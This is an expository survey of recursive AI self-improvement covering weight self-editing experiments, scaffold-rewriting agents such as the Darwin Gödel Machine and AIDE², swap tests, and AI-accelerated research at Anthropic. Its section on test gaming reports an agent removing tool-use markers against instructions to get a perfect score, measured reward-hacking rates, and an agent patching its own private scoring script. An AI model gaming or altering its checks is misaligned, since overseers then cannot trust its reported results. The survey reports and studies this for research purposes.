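Before a session, the model answers 256 practice problems and a program grades the answers. The model receives the graded answers with a summary of how many were right, how many ran out of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model writes), and how often the finished ones were right. In one session with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 80.5% of the answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of the finished ones were right.

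The instructions explain that the weights are the model's own and ask it to become better at competition mathematics by changing them. In each turn the model writes a few sentences about its plan and does one of the following:

- run Python code that reads its weights or saves new values for them
- answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both
- read its hidden states, meaning its activations at each layer, on texts of its choice

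The model can run code 200 times, but it can run the network only 20 times, whether to answer problems or to read hidden states. Fan and colleagues call these network runs forward passes, and each one covers a whole batch of answers or texts.

To judge an edit, the model runs a paired test, in which the original and the edited version answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For m problems, the test reports

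δ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m

where dᵢ is the edited version's share of right answers to problem i minus the original's. If the edited version gets three of four answers right and the original gets two, d is 0.25. Because both versions face the same problems, neither can do better by drawing easier ones.

The Python session blocks gradients, which ordinary training uses to determine which way to change each weight, so the model has to choose every new value itself. In SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues' method, a model wrote its own training material, but gradients still determined the new weights. In this session, the model also cannot edit the layers that handle input and output, or multiply a whole set of weights by one number, which could act like a change of temperature. The model that does the reasoning keeps its original weights throughout the session, so a bad edit cannot damage its reasoning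 partway through.

### The directional edit

Several of the model's edits weaken one direction in its hidden states. The model averages its hidden states over some answers that finished and over some that ran out of tokens. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction u. Each layer writes its output through matrices, which are tables of weights. If W is one of these, the edit replaces it with

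W − αuuᵀW

where uuᵀW is the part of W that writes along u, and α is the fraction to remove. With α = 0.5 and u = (1, 0), a small example looks like this:

```
  W        uuᵀW      W − 0.5uuᵀW
2   1      2   1       1   0.5
0   3      0   0       0   3
```

Here u picks out the first of two output numbers, so the edit halves the first row and leaves the second unchanged. The input (1, 1) used to produce (3, 3) and now produces (1.5, 3). In the real model, u usually spreads across thousands of output numbers, and the edit changes most weights in the matrix slightly.

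The edit multiplies the component of W's output along u by 1 − α. Setting α to 1 removes that component, while setting it to 5 makes the component four times as large and reverses its direction.

In one early session, the model first edited late layers, where the finished and unfinished answers differed most. Its tests showed that these edits mostly made it worse. It then moved to layer 8 of 64, computed the direction u from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and removed 5% of it from two matrices. The model did better with this edit in all three tests. On new problems, accuracy rose by 1.1 points, which was barely statistically significant.

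### A stronger model editing a weaker one

Fan and colleagues built on *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, published earlier the same month. In that paper, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a far smaller relative of the 27B model, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the smaller model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

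The small model was better at mathematics than its first score suggests. Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that its problem was getting stuck repeating itself. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that the share of answers that reached the token limit fell from 93% to 33%. Astra had almost no success with a small Google model that rarely gets stuck, raising its score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

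*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains how the edit worked. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing productive reasoning and a version that went in circles, and used them to find the direction u. Removing u from two layers raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%. Reversing it raised accuracy to 48% at α = 3, while editing along a random direction gave only 12.5%. The final edit used α = 6, but only on the parts of the two layers that contributed most to the loops.

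Barry then replaced most of Astra's search with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution that satisfies linear conditions. Astra had spent about eight hours choosing which weights to change and by how much. The linear program took a few minutes, changed an eighth as many weights and did about as well. The edited model still reached 47.8% on MATH-500 when a simple repetition detector supplied the examples for u instead of a language model, though Barry kept the two layers that Astra had chosen.

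*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) adds that Astra's prompt had mentioned loops as a possible problem, and that the edit is a form of activation steering, a known technique for pushing a network's activations in a chosen direction. Honnibal (2026), in *'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, thinks a human engineer could have done the same. These are good objections to the idea that Astra has a superhuman sense for weights, but they matter less for self-improvement, which only requires an AI to do an engineer's work by itself.

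### Results of the eight sessions

In the earlier experiment, the editor was much more capable than the model it edited. Fan and colleagues used the same model for both roles. Their main series had eight sessions with an added safeguard. After the model settled on an edit, the program running the session tested the edit on 256 practice problems that the model could not otherwise use. The model then decided whether to submit the edit. Fan and colleagues tested each submitted edit on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers per problem.

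| Session | Edit | Change in the safeguard test | Change on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 points | +0.5 (not significant) |
| 2 | Directional edit with α = 5 in layer 63 | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 3 and 4 | None kept | | Withdrawn |
| 5 | Decay setting raised by 0.5 in one layer | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 6 | Decay setting lowered by 0.5 in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
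| 7 | None kept | | Withdrawn |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

The best edit, which was not directional, raised the time-step bias. This is a small group of weights in the 48 of the model's 64 layers that use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text so far and lets older parts fade. The bias affects how quickly they fade. The model's explanation is that raising it makes the summary fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. This is plausible, but the higher score does not prove it.

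The model was not good at predicting the effects of its edits. In sessions 1 and 8 it made the same kind of change and saw the same gain on the safeguard test, but one edit gained 0.5 points on the final test and the other gained 6.6. The safeguard test was a rough guide partly because it had a limit of 4,096 tokens, while the final test allowed 16,384. In sessions 5 and 6 the model changed the same kind of setting in opposite directions, though in different layers, and neither change helped. It found good edits mainly by testing many and discarding most of them. This worked because the model accepted bad results. It withdrew in five of the eight sessions, three times because everything it tried had failed its own tests.

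### Where the 6.6 points came from

An answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. On the held-out problems, the original model ran out in 33.6% of its answers and so finished 66.4%. It was right in 57.2% of all answers, which means that it was right in

57.2 / 66.4 = 86.1%

of those it finished. After the edit from session 8, it finished 73.9% of its answers and was right in

63.8 / 73.9 = 86.3%

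of them. The edit therefore let about 7.5 more answers in every 100 finish, and the model got these right about as often as the others. That accounts for 6.5 of the 6.6 points. The same calculation for session 2 again gives 86.1%.

The model had learned to finish more often, but not to make fewer mistakes. The edit is still useful. A developer could let the model complete some of the unfinished answers by raising the limit, since only 5.6% of the original model's answers were loops and many of the other unfinished ones may just have been long. But those answers would then take more computing every time, while the edit takes a few hours of computing once.

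Fan and colleagues also gave the model a lot of help in finding this weakness. They told it about the unfinished answers in the summary at the start, and instructed it to make an edit that would reduce that failure without lowering accuracy. They also gave it four helper functions, which found a layer's output matrices, scaled a direction to length 1, computed the direction between two averages, and calculated W − αuuᵀW. Together these functions come close to a recipe for the directional edit, though the model still had to choose the answers to compare, the layer and the strength. Its best edit, which changed the time-step bias, did not need any of these functions.

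The evidence also comes from few attempts. The 27B model submitted an edit of its own weights in four of 12 sessions, counting four earlier ones, and three of the edits brought a significant gain. All the models belonged to one family, Qwen3.5. Fan and colleagues measured the gains on mathematics. A summary that fades faster could make the model worse at tasks that depend on a detail much earlier in a long text.

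### Why eight sessions are not eight rounds

Each of the eight sessions began with the original weights, and the sessions differed only in the random seed for the model's replies. The edit from session 8 therefore contains nothing from session 2, and no earlier edit had improved the model that wrote it. Fan and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that accuracy "only rises" over the sessions, with "each edit improving on the last". Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of recursive self-improvement, accordingly reports eight consecutive rounds of improvement. Another version of the abstract more accurately describes "each edit replacing the last".

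The rise in accuracy depends on the order of the sessions. The three submitted edits happened to score 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, in that order. If session 8 had come first, the same rule would have replaced its edit with a worse one. Three unrelated results would be in rising order by chance one time in six.

To test for recursion, researchers would let the edited model run the next session on itself and compare how often it and the original found a good edit. Fan and colleagues mention further rounds as future work. An edited model might be a slightly better editor, because its replies during a session also have a length limit. But these gains would stop once the model finished every answer. If it still got 86% of them right, its accuracy would be 86%, and to go further it would need an edit that made it better at mathematics.

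### Repairing a damaged copy

When an edit fails, the model may have edited badly, or there may be no simple edit that would help. Fan and colleagues therefore made a fault they knew an edit could fix. In a copy of the 27B model, they replaced eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers about 200 times as large as its usual weights. The copy could no longer solve any of the problems. The undamaged model had to repair the copy, knowing only that some values were corrupted.

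The model first edited the earliest layers, but its tests showed that this did not help. It then calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight in each output matrix. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 163 in the others it examined. The model capped every weight in the damaged matrix at 15 times the median, and did the same in 19 matrices from other layers that it had flagged as possibly damaged.

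The repaired copy solved 33.0% of 200 held-out text problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. On six sets of image tasks, its accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's score. The model had used only text problems to make the repair, so it had fixed the actual fault and not just adapted the copy to those problems.

The model also did some harm by changing the other 19 matrices, which lowered the copy's score on the text problems by 22 points. When Fan and colleagues applied only its change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0% of the problems. The model had not tested the other changes separately.

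This fault was unusually easy to find. In a preliminary test, random numbers 20 or 60 times the usual size had hardly reduced the model's accuracy, so the researchers needed an extreme fault to break it, which shows up in simple statistics. The repair shrank the random numbers to about ten times the usual size, which the rest of the network could tolerate, but did not recover the original weights. The model could do all this without knowing what layer 30 was for. An unwanted behavior learned in training would probably involve weights of ordinary size, so a search for outliers would miss it.

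### Four model sizes

Fan and colleagues gave the same tools to Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. The table shows what each model did with its own weights in the sessions before the main series.

| Model | Code runs that failed | Paired tests | How it edited | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 90% | 0 | Made no edit | No change |
| 4B | 12% | 17 | Mostly guessed, for example by adding random noise | Solved nothing in its tests, then withdrew |
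| 9B | 37% | 18 | Mostly added random noise to its last layers | Submitted an edit that cut accuracy from 47.5% to 0% |
| 27B, first session | 25% | 5 | Weakened a direction it had measured | Withdrew when a broader test showed almost no gain |
| 27B, second session | 12% | 15 | Weakened a measured direction in layer 8 | Submitted an edit that raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% |

The 2B model never managed to run itself. At one point it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model could run experiments but ignored the results. In every test, its original version solved 40–50% of the problems and the edited version solved none, yet it kept adding edits until it had changed 240 sets of weights. It withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show a loss. It concluded that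 its changes had made things worse or had no effect, and submitted them anyway.

The 27B model did better mainly because it was a more competent experimenter. All four models could read every one of their weights, but the smaller ones made little use of this. In the repair task, the 9B model's code printed a figure showing that the values in the damaged matrix were about eight times as spread out as those in any other, but the model did not comment on it. Zhang and colleagues had argued that a system needs a complete description of itself to keep improving. These failures suggest that it also needs a fair amount of research skill to use one.

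The comparison between sizes is limited because each smaller model had only one session on its own weights and none took part in the main series. The 27B model's successful session also had the lower token limit, which made tests faster and allowed more of them. When it had the same limit as the smaller models, it withdrew its edit. The repair task is a fairer comparison because all four models worked under the same limits. Only the 27B model improved its damaged copy, but each model had only one attempt.

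### Can a neural network usefully rewrite itself?

In the 2008 debate, a commenter suggested that an AI made of learned coefficients might be barely able to reorganise them. The study refutes the strongest version of this claim, that a neural network cannot improve itself by rewriting its weights. A fairly small open model improved itself this way, and the improvement extended to problems it had not seen.

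A weaker version still holds. The successful edits adjusted one type of setting or one direction, and none reorganised what the model had learned. The model also did not need introspection, because it studied itself with tools that would work equally well on another network, as Astra's edit of the small Qwen model shows.

An AI system improving itself would also have no reason to avoid gradients. Fan and colleagues blocked them to find out what the model could do by reasoning alone. An AI could use its understanding of itself to choose what to change, such as the time-step bias, and then let ordinary training find the best values instead of having to guess them.

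Each round of self-rewriting is short. Sessions in the main series could last up to three hours, and the eight sessions produced two significant gains, so one gain took about 12 hours of session time, not counting the final evaluation. The most successful sessions ran on a single graphics chip. Rounds this short could allow fast self-improvement if the model kept finding edits that added new abilities, but in both studies the large gains for an undamaged language model came mainly from helping it finish its answers.

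## Agents that rewrite their own program: the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE²

An agent can rewrite its scaffold far more easily than its weights, because a language model that can program can read all of the scaffold's code and see what each part is for. Several groups have therefore built systems that rewrite the program around the model and leave its weights unchanged. These systems have made large gains on programming and research tasks. Showing that they have also become better at improving themselves is much harder, and few studies have tested this properly.

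### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with tests. Their system, the DGM, starts with one simple coding agent: the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working children have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
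2. Use the records of the parent's test runs to propose one new feature. The parent then writes this feature into a copy of its own code.
3. Test the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The DGM keeps weaker agents in its archive because a change may help only in combination with later ones. In the main run, two agents in the best agent's line of descent scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line. The archive also limits the damage from a bad edit. If an agent breaks its own editing tool, it has to use the broken tool to repair it, but the DGM can go back to an earlier agent. When the researchers removed the archive and always edited the latest working version, poor edits made further progress harder.

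After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. These scores are now out of date. By November 2026, an inexpensive model in the same starting scaffold solved 64% of a sample of SWE-bench before any self-improvement.

A good engineer might have made these changes. The agent learned to replace particular lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The changes also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the run. It solved 19.0% of the tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the final one.

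Zhang and colleagues argue that this loop is recursive because rewriting an agent is a programming task, so a better programmer should make better rewrites. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and the gains soon tapered off. This supports the argument, but the two runs soon had different agents to improve, and some agents are easier to improve than others. The DGM could not change its tests, its rule for choosing parents or the procedure that proposed new features.

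### AIDE²

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied a similar idea to agents that do AI research. Their system AIDE², built at the company Weco AI, has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a task, such as training a model to make better predictions, and rewrites the code for it until a fixed budget runs out. It sees a public score for each attempt and submits one solution. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's program. The grade of a research agent a is

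g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

where T is the number of tasks and each r is the score of the agent's solution to one task on private data. A new version replaces the current one only if its grade is higher. Because the budget is fixed, it cannot win just by using more computing power.

In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven of them each became the new best version in turn, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The researchers then tested two of these versions on four benchmarks that were not used in the run. Higher scores are better in every column.

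| Research agent | Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | Machine learning contests (MLE-Bench) | Machine learning research (FML-Bench) | Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| Version 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| Version 85 (final) | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Weco's own agent, after two years of human work | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

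The final version matched or beat Weco's own agent on all four. The weather result is the most striking because none of the tasks in the run involved weather or physics, but it rests on three attempts at a single task. On the programming contests, even the starting version did as well as Weco's agent, so that comparison is less demanding than it looks.

The starting version had two obvious weaknesses. It always built on its best solution so far, and it put the full history of its work into every prompt. The final version divides its attempts among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also replaces the history with a short summary, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter by the end of a run. When the budget is a sum of money, shorter prompts leave more for further attempts.

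The run was less recursive than the paper's title suggests. Weco's own agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed every rewrite. When a version was accepted, the agent edited that version next, but no accepted version took over the editing. In the formula from Liu and colleagues' survey, X improved but the improver I stayed the same.

The outer agent could read the whole program, yet 92 of its 99 proposals failed to raise the grade. Even in readable code, predicting how a change will affect results on dozens of tasks is much harder than seeing what a part does. AIDE² therefore relied on testing, as the 27B model did when it edited its weights.

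### ELITE: merging changes without scoring them

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tried to avoid most of this testing. In each round of their method, ELITE, the model reads the agent's current code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a particular weakness. It builds each improvement into a separate copy of the agent, and short scripts check that the copies run. The model then reads the code of the working copies, decides which changes complement, duplicate or obstruct one another, and writes one new version that combines the compatible ones. If this version passes a stricter set of scripts, it replaces the current agent. In one case, the first copy could read a command's complete output, the second could tell if the command had failed, and the merged version could do both.

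The researchers compared ELITE with the DGM and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), a successor to the DGM that rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. All three started from the same scaffold and used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and HGM tested their candidates on 60 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The scores are averages over three runs.

| | Starting agent | DGM | HGM | ELITE |
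|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Task runs used to choose changes | | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Hours | | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Tokens (millions, estimated) | | 2,900 | 2,100 | 80 |

The first row's scores are inflated for the DGM and HGM, because both methods had selected their agents on the same 60 tasks. Their gains almost disappeared on the other two benchmarks, which no method had used. They had adapted to the 60 tasks, which ELITE could not do because it had no scores. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again did worst on the first benchmark and best on the other two, but its lead was smaller and the older methods had only one run each.

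In ELITE, the model's reading of the code replaces most tests, so the system still has an evaluator. The scripts are also essential, because without them the final agent solved only 59.4%, 51.3% and 45.3% of the three sets of tasks, which is worse than the starting agent. The model's reading does not guarantee progress. In one run that the researchers tested afterwards, the first merged version raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%, but the rest of the run added only five points, with two drops along the way.

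### What testing costs

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) gave agents a series of programming tasks and let them update their scaffold, skills or notes along the way. They measured the "RSI tax", which is the number of tokens an agent spends on improving itself rather than on doing the tasks. Three of the methods compared versions by rerunning them on earlier tasks. This verification took 74.8%, 78.1% and 93.6% of their tax, and the tax was always larger than the number of tokens spent on the tasks. In one series, the method EvoSkill spent 497 million tokens retesting old versions and 182 million doing the 89 tasks.

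A far simpler method matched or exceeded the accuracy of the other three with both models and on both benchmarks, and used 66–71% fewer tokens on average. After every four tasks, the model looked at recent failures and, without running any tests, revised a note to itself of at most 2,048 tokens, which it then read before each new task.

However, both series were short. One had 89 tasks, and in the other the agent started afresh after every 15, so the agent had few tasks left in which to benefit from an improvement that took a lot of work. A company that planned to run the improved agent a million times could justify much more testing.

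Testing also takes time, which matters more for the speed of a takeoff. AIDE² needed about two hours for each proposal. The DGM took two weeks for 80 rounds, or about four hours each, even with two running at once. ELITE's rounds took half an hour. A faster model would shorten the time the agent spends thinking during a test, but not the time it spends waiting for a program to run.

### How agents game their tests

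The more a system relies on tests, the more it gains from exploiting their flaws. The DGM's developers, Zhang and colleagues, once used it to reduce how often a model falsely reported using a tool. Their test looked for markers that the program recorded whenever it used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to.

An agent can also game a test without changing it. To measure this, Srikanth and colleagues asked their research agents to speed up small programs for graphics chips, showing them only how fast each program ran in isolation. The researchers then used the programs to train real networks. They counted a program as reward hacking if it was at least slightly faster in isolation but crashed in real use or lost more than half of its speed advantage. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the starting version of the agent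 to 39% for version 47 and 32% for the final version, compared with 39% for Weco's own agent.

This is encouraging, because nobody had selected the agents for it and the tasks were of a new kind. But there were only 38 cases, so the number fell from 21 to 12, and the final version did better than Weco's agent in just three. The measure also counts programs that failed in real use without any attempt to cheat. Srikanth and colleagues cannot say which rewrites made the difference. One candidate is a line the final version adds to its prompts to remind the model that hidden data will decide its score.

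The private scores probably helped too. About a quarter of the working rewrites that AIDE² rejected had better public scores than the current version but worse private ones. A loop that used only the public scores would have accepted them.

Keeping test data private protects a test only if the agent cannot interfere with how the test runs. In AIDE², one task's private scoring script crashed whenever a single case failed. The final version contains a patch that prevents this. The patch was useful, but it shows that an agent's program could affect its own private test. Another rewrite could have used the same access to cheat.

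Chance can mislead a loop even if no agent cheats. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what happens if every proposal is worthless and the scores differ only by luck. The second score is the highest so far with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. A loop that keeps every new record will therefore accept, on average,

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

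of N worthless proposals. For 99 proposals this comes to 4.2. AIDE² accepted seven in its main run, and two and four in two further runs. Real scores are not as independent as the calculation assumes, but the number of accepted changes is clearly weak evidence of improvement. The held-out benchmarks are much stronger evidence.

A held-out test can still share the evaluator's mistakes. If a language model grades the work and prefers long answers, the loop will produce longer answers, and a second model with the same preference will also score them higher. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the number of correct ones stayed the same. Most developers avoid this problem by choosing tasks that a computer can check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) finds that 69% of 45 self-improving systems rely on a test suite, an answer key or something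 similar.

### The test for recursive gain

A loop is recursive only if the improved agent is also a better improver. The direct way to find out is to give the original and the improved agent the same third agent to work on, with the same budget, and compare the results. Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. If G(s, I) is the average gain that improver I achieves from starting agent s, the test asks whether

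G(s, I_new) > G(s, I_old)

A single run is not enough to answer this, because the improver and the agent it works on change together. Suppose agents A and B have the same score, but any improver would raise A's score by 10 points and B's by 80. If the old improver worked on A and the new one on B, the new one would look eight times as good even though the two were equal. A better improver may also look worse than its predecessor because the easy improvements have already been made.

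Of 90 studies that call their own systems recursively self-improving, 26 claim that the improver itself got better. Only four of these compare an earlier improver with a later one, giving both the same starting point and budget.

Srikanth and colleagues ran such a test, which they call an ignition test. They had version 47 and Weco's agent each try to improve a copy of version 47, in three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for version 47 and 0.782 for Weco's agent. Version 47 came close to its final grade after about 20 steps and Weco's agent after about 40. That difference would be important if it held up, but the runs varied too much to tell, and the researchers could not afford more. Version 47 had done better than Weco's agent at several kinds of research, but it was not measurably better at improving a research agent.

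Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a clearer result in *Hyperagents*. They extended the DGM so it could also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. The system first worked on agents that predict whether conferences will accept research papers and agents that design rewards for training robots. The researchers then froze the resulting improvers and gave them 50 attempts to improve an agent for the unrelated task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The new improvers made large gains, while the original improver typically gained nothing and improvers from runs of an adapted DGM gained little or nothing. The system's changes to itself included a lasting memory and a way to track its scores.

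The starting agent for this test scored zero because it did not write its answers in the required format. An improver that had learned to look for such faults could raise the score a lot with one fix, so the result may be better evidence about the first steps of a self-improvement loop than about later ones. *Hyperagents* states that the experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

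*RSIFlow* (2026) also compares successive versions of an improver on the same starting agent, and the later versions did better.

One successful swap test shows that the improver got better once. An open-ended loop would have to pass the test repeatedly, and a loop that speeds up would need larger gains each time. If the second improver were 50% better than the first, the third 10% better than the second, and the fourth no better than the third, the loop would pass the first test easily but still level off.

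### Do fixed weights set a ceiling?

The DGM's developers accept that its fixed model limits what it can achieve. A scaffold can give a model tools, a memory and a second attempt, but the model still has to come up with every idea. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) agrees that fixed weights eventually set a ceiling, but denies that they alone show that a loop will slow down steadily before reaching it.

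Their argument starts with a measure of quality that cannot exceed 1. If V₀ is the quality at the start and ηₜ is the gain in round t, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. How soon this happens depends on which changes the agent can reach. If that set stays the same, the agent gradually uses up the good ones. But a new tool may enlarge the set. For example, an agent might write a script that isolates tests from one another, and could then check repairs that it had no way to check before. Gains could continue this way, or even grow for a time, without any change to the weights. An auditor who looked only for retraining would miss it.

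This is a good reason to monitor scaffolds as well as weights, but it is not yet evidence that scaffold rewrites keep a loop going. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a rewrite can enlarge the set and that the weights fix a maximum. The inequality holds for any score with an upper limit, so it also applies to a system that retrains itself. They propose, but have not run, an experiment that would hold the model fixed, add tools one at a time, and measure the gain per round and the number of tasks the agent can solve at least once in many attempts. In their own data, coding agents gain less with each round of revision. In separate real projects, the amount of code changed also falls from one step to the next, but the same happened with human programmers before AI tools, so the cause can't be inferred from the pattern.

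The AIDE² experiments suggest that the ceiling can be well above what a model achieves in a simple scaffold. On ALE-Bench, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final scaffold and a larger budget, while Anthropic's much stronger Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting scaffold and the same budget. On MLE-Bench, though, the final scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance. Most of the gains came early. Version 47 of AIDE² was already about as good as version 85 on three of the four held-out benchmarks, and ELITE made most of its progress on SWE-bench Pro in one round. We would expect this if a simple scaffold has a limited number of serious faults and a capable model finds them quickly.

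In principle, a scaffold can contain any program, including one that trains a new network and passes the difficult work to it. An agent could do this without changing its own weights, and those weights would no longer limit the whole system. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper mentions letting an agent rewrite its training program, but leaves this for later because training a model takes so much computing power. The approach would also require the agent to be a good enough AI researcher to train a model better than the one it runs on.

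## AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

People and AI models train leading models together, and no agent does it alone. At Anthropic, researchers use the current Claude model to write code and run experiments for the next one, which then helps build its successor. This is the largest self-improvement loop measured so far. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

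### What Claude can do

METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, measures their skill by the length of the tasks they complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with a horizon of 12 hours may finish much sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives these horizons along with measurements from inside the company:

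| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon on software tasks | 4 minutes (March 2024) | 12 hours (early 2026) |
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended programming tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speed-up of a program that trains a small model | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |

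The horizon has recently doubled about every four months. Mythos Preview, a Claude model from spring 2026, reached at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In November METR added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

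For the last row of the table, Claude had to make a training program run as fast as possible while it still passed the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting program left a lot of room for improvement, so a real training run is unlikely to become 52 times faster, but the result is still useful for comparing Claude with people.

Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents carry out a whole research project on an open problem in AI safety: how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring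 rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

The effect of all this on the company's speed is harder to estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the new code is for work that people would have left undone. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one type of error, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because it would never have spent that time on them.

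Success on benchmark tasks may also be a poor guide to success in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's.

### What people still decide

People at Anthropic still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. To see how well Claude might make these decisions, Anthropic looked for moments in real research sessions where the researcher had made a mistake in choosing what to do next. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best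 model of November 2025 won 51% of the 129 comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

The researcher had chosen badly at these moments. At another 127, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The models are therefore becoming useful for catching a researcher's mistakes, but the test does not show that they could direct the research.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff considered none of them useful. This is a significant weakness for a self-improvement loop, which needs tests that show whether the next model is better. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks that a computer can check, but thought it unlikely that the model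 could fully automate AI research.

Anthropic has begun to track how much of its research AI performs, using a measure introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extrapolated the trend and expected Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027. By his estimate, people were still leading most of it in November 2026.

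Anthropic argues that AI can greatly speed up progress even if people keep this role. Most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is good at that. But the work left to people limits the total gain, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If people must still do a tenth of the original work at their old speed, the job can't go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Code review has already become such a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes so much code. A second copy of Claude now also reviews each change. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. This helps with the bottleneck, but Claude increasingly judges its own work, and a reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the author.

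### METR's measurement of the speed-up

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further improvement. METR began an investigation inside the company in August and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November.

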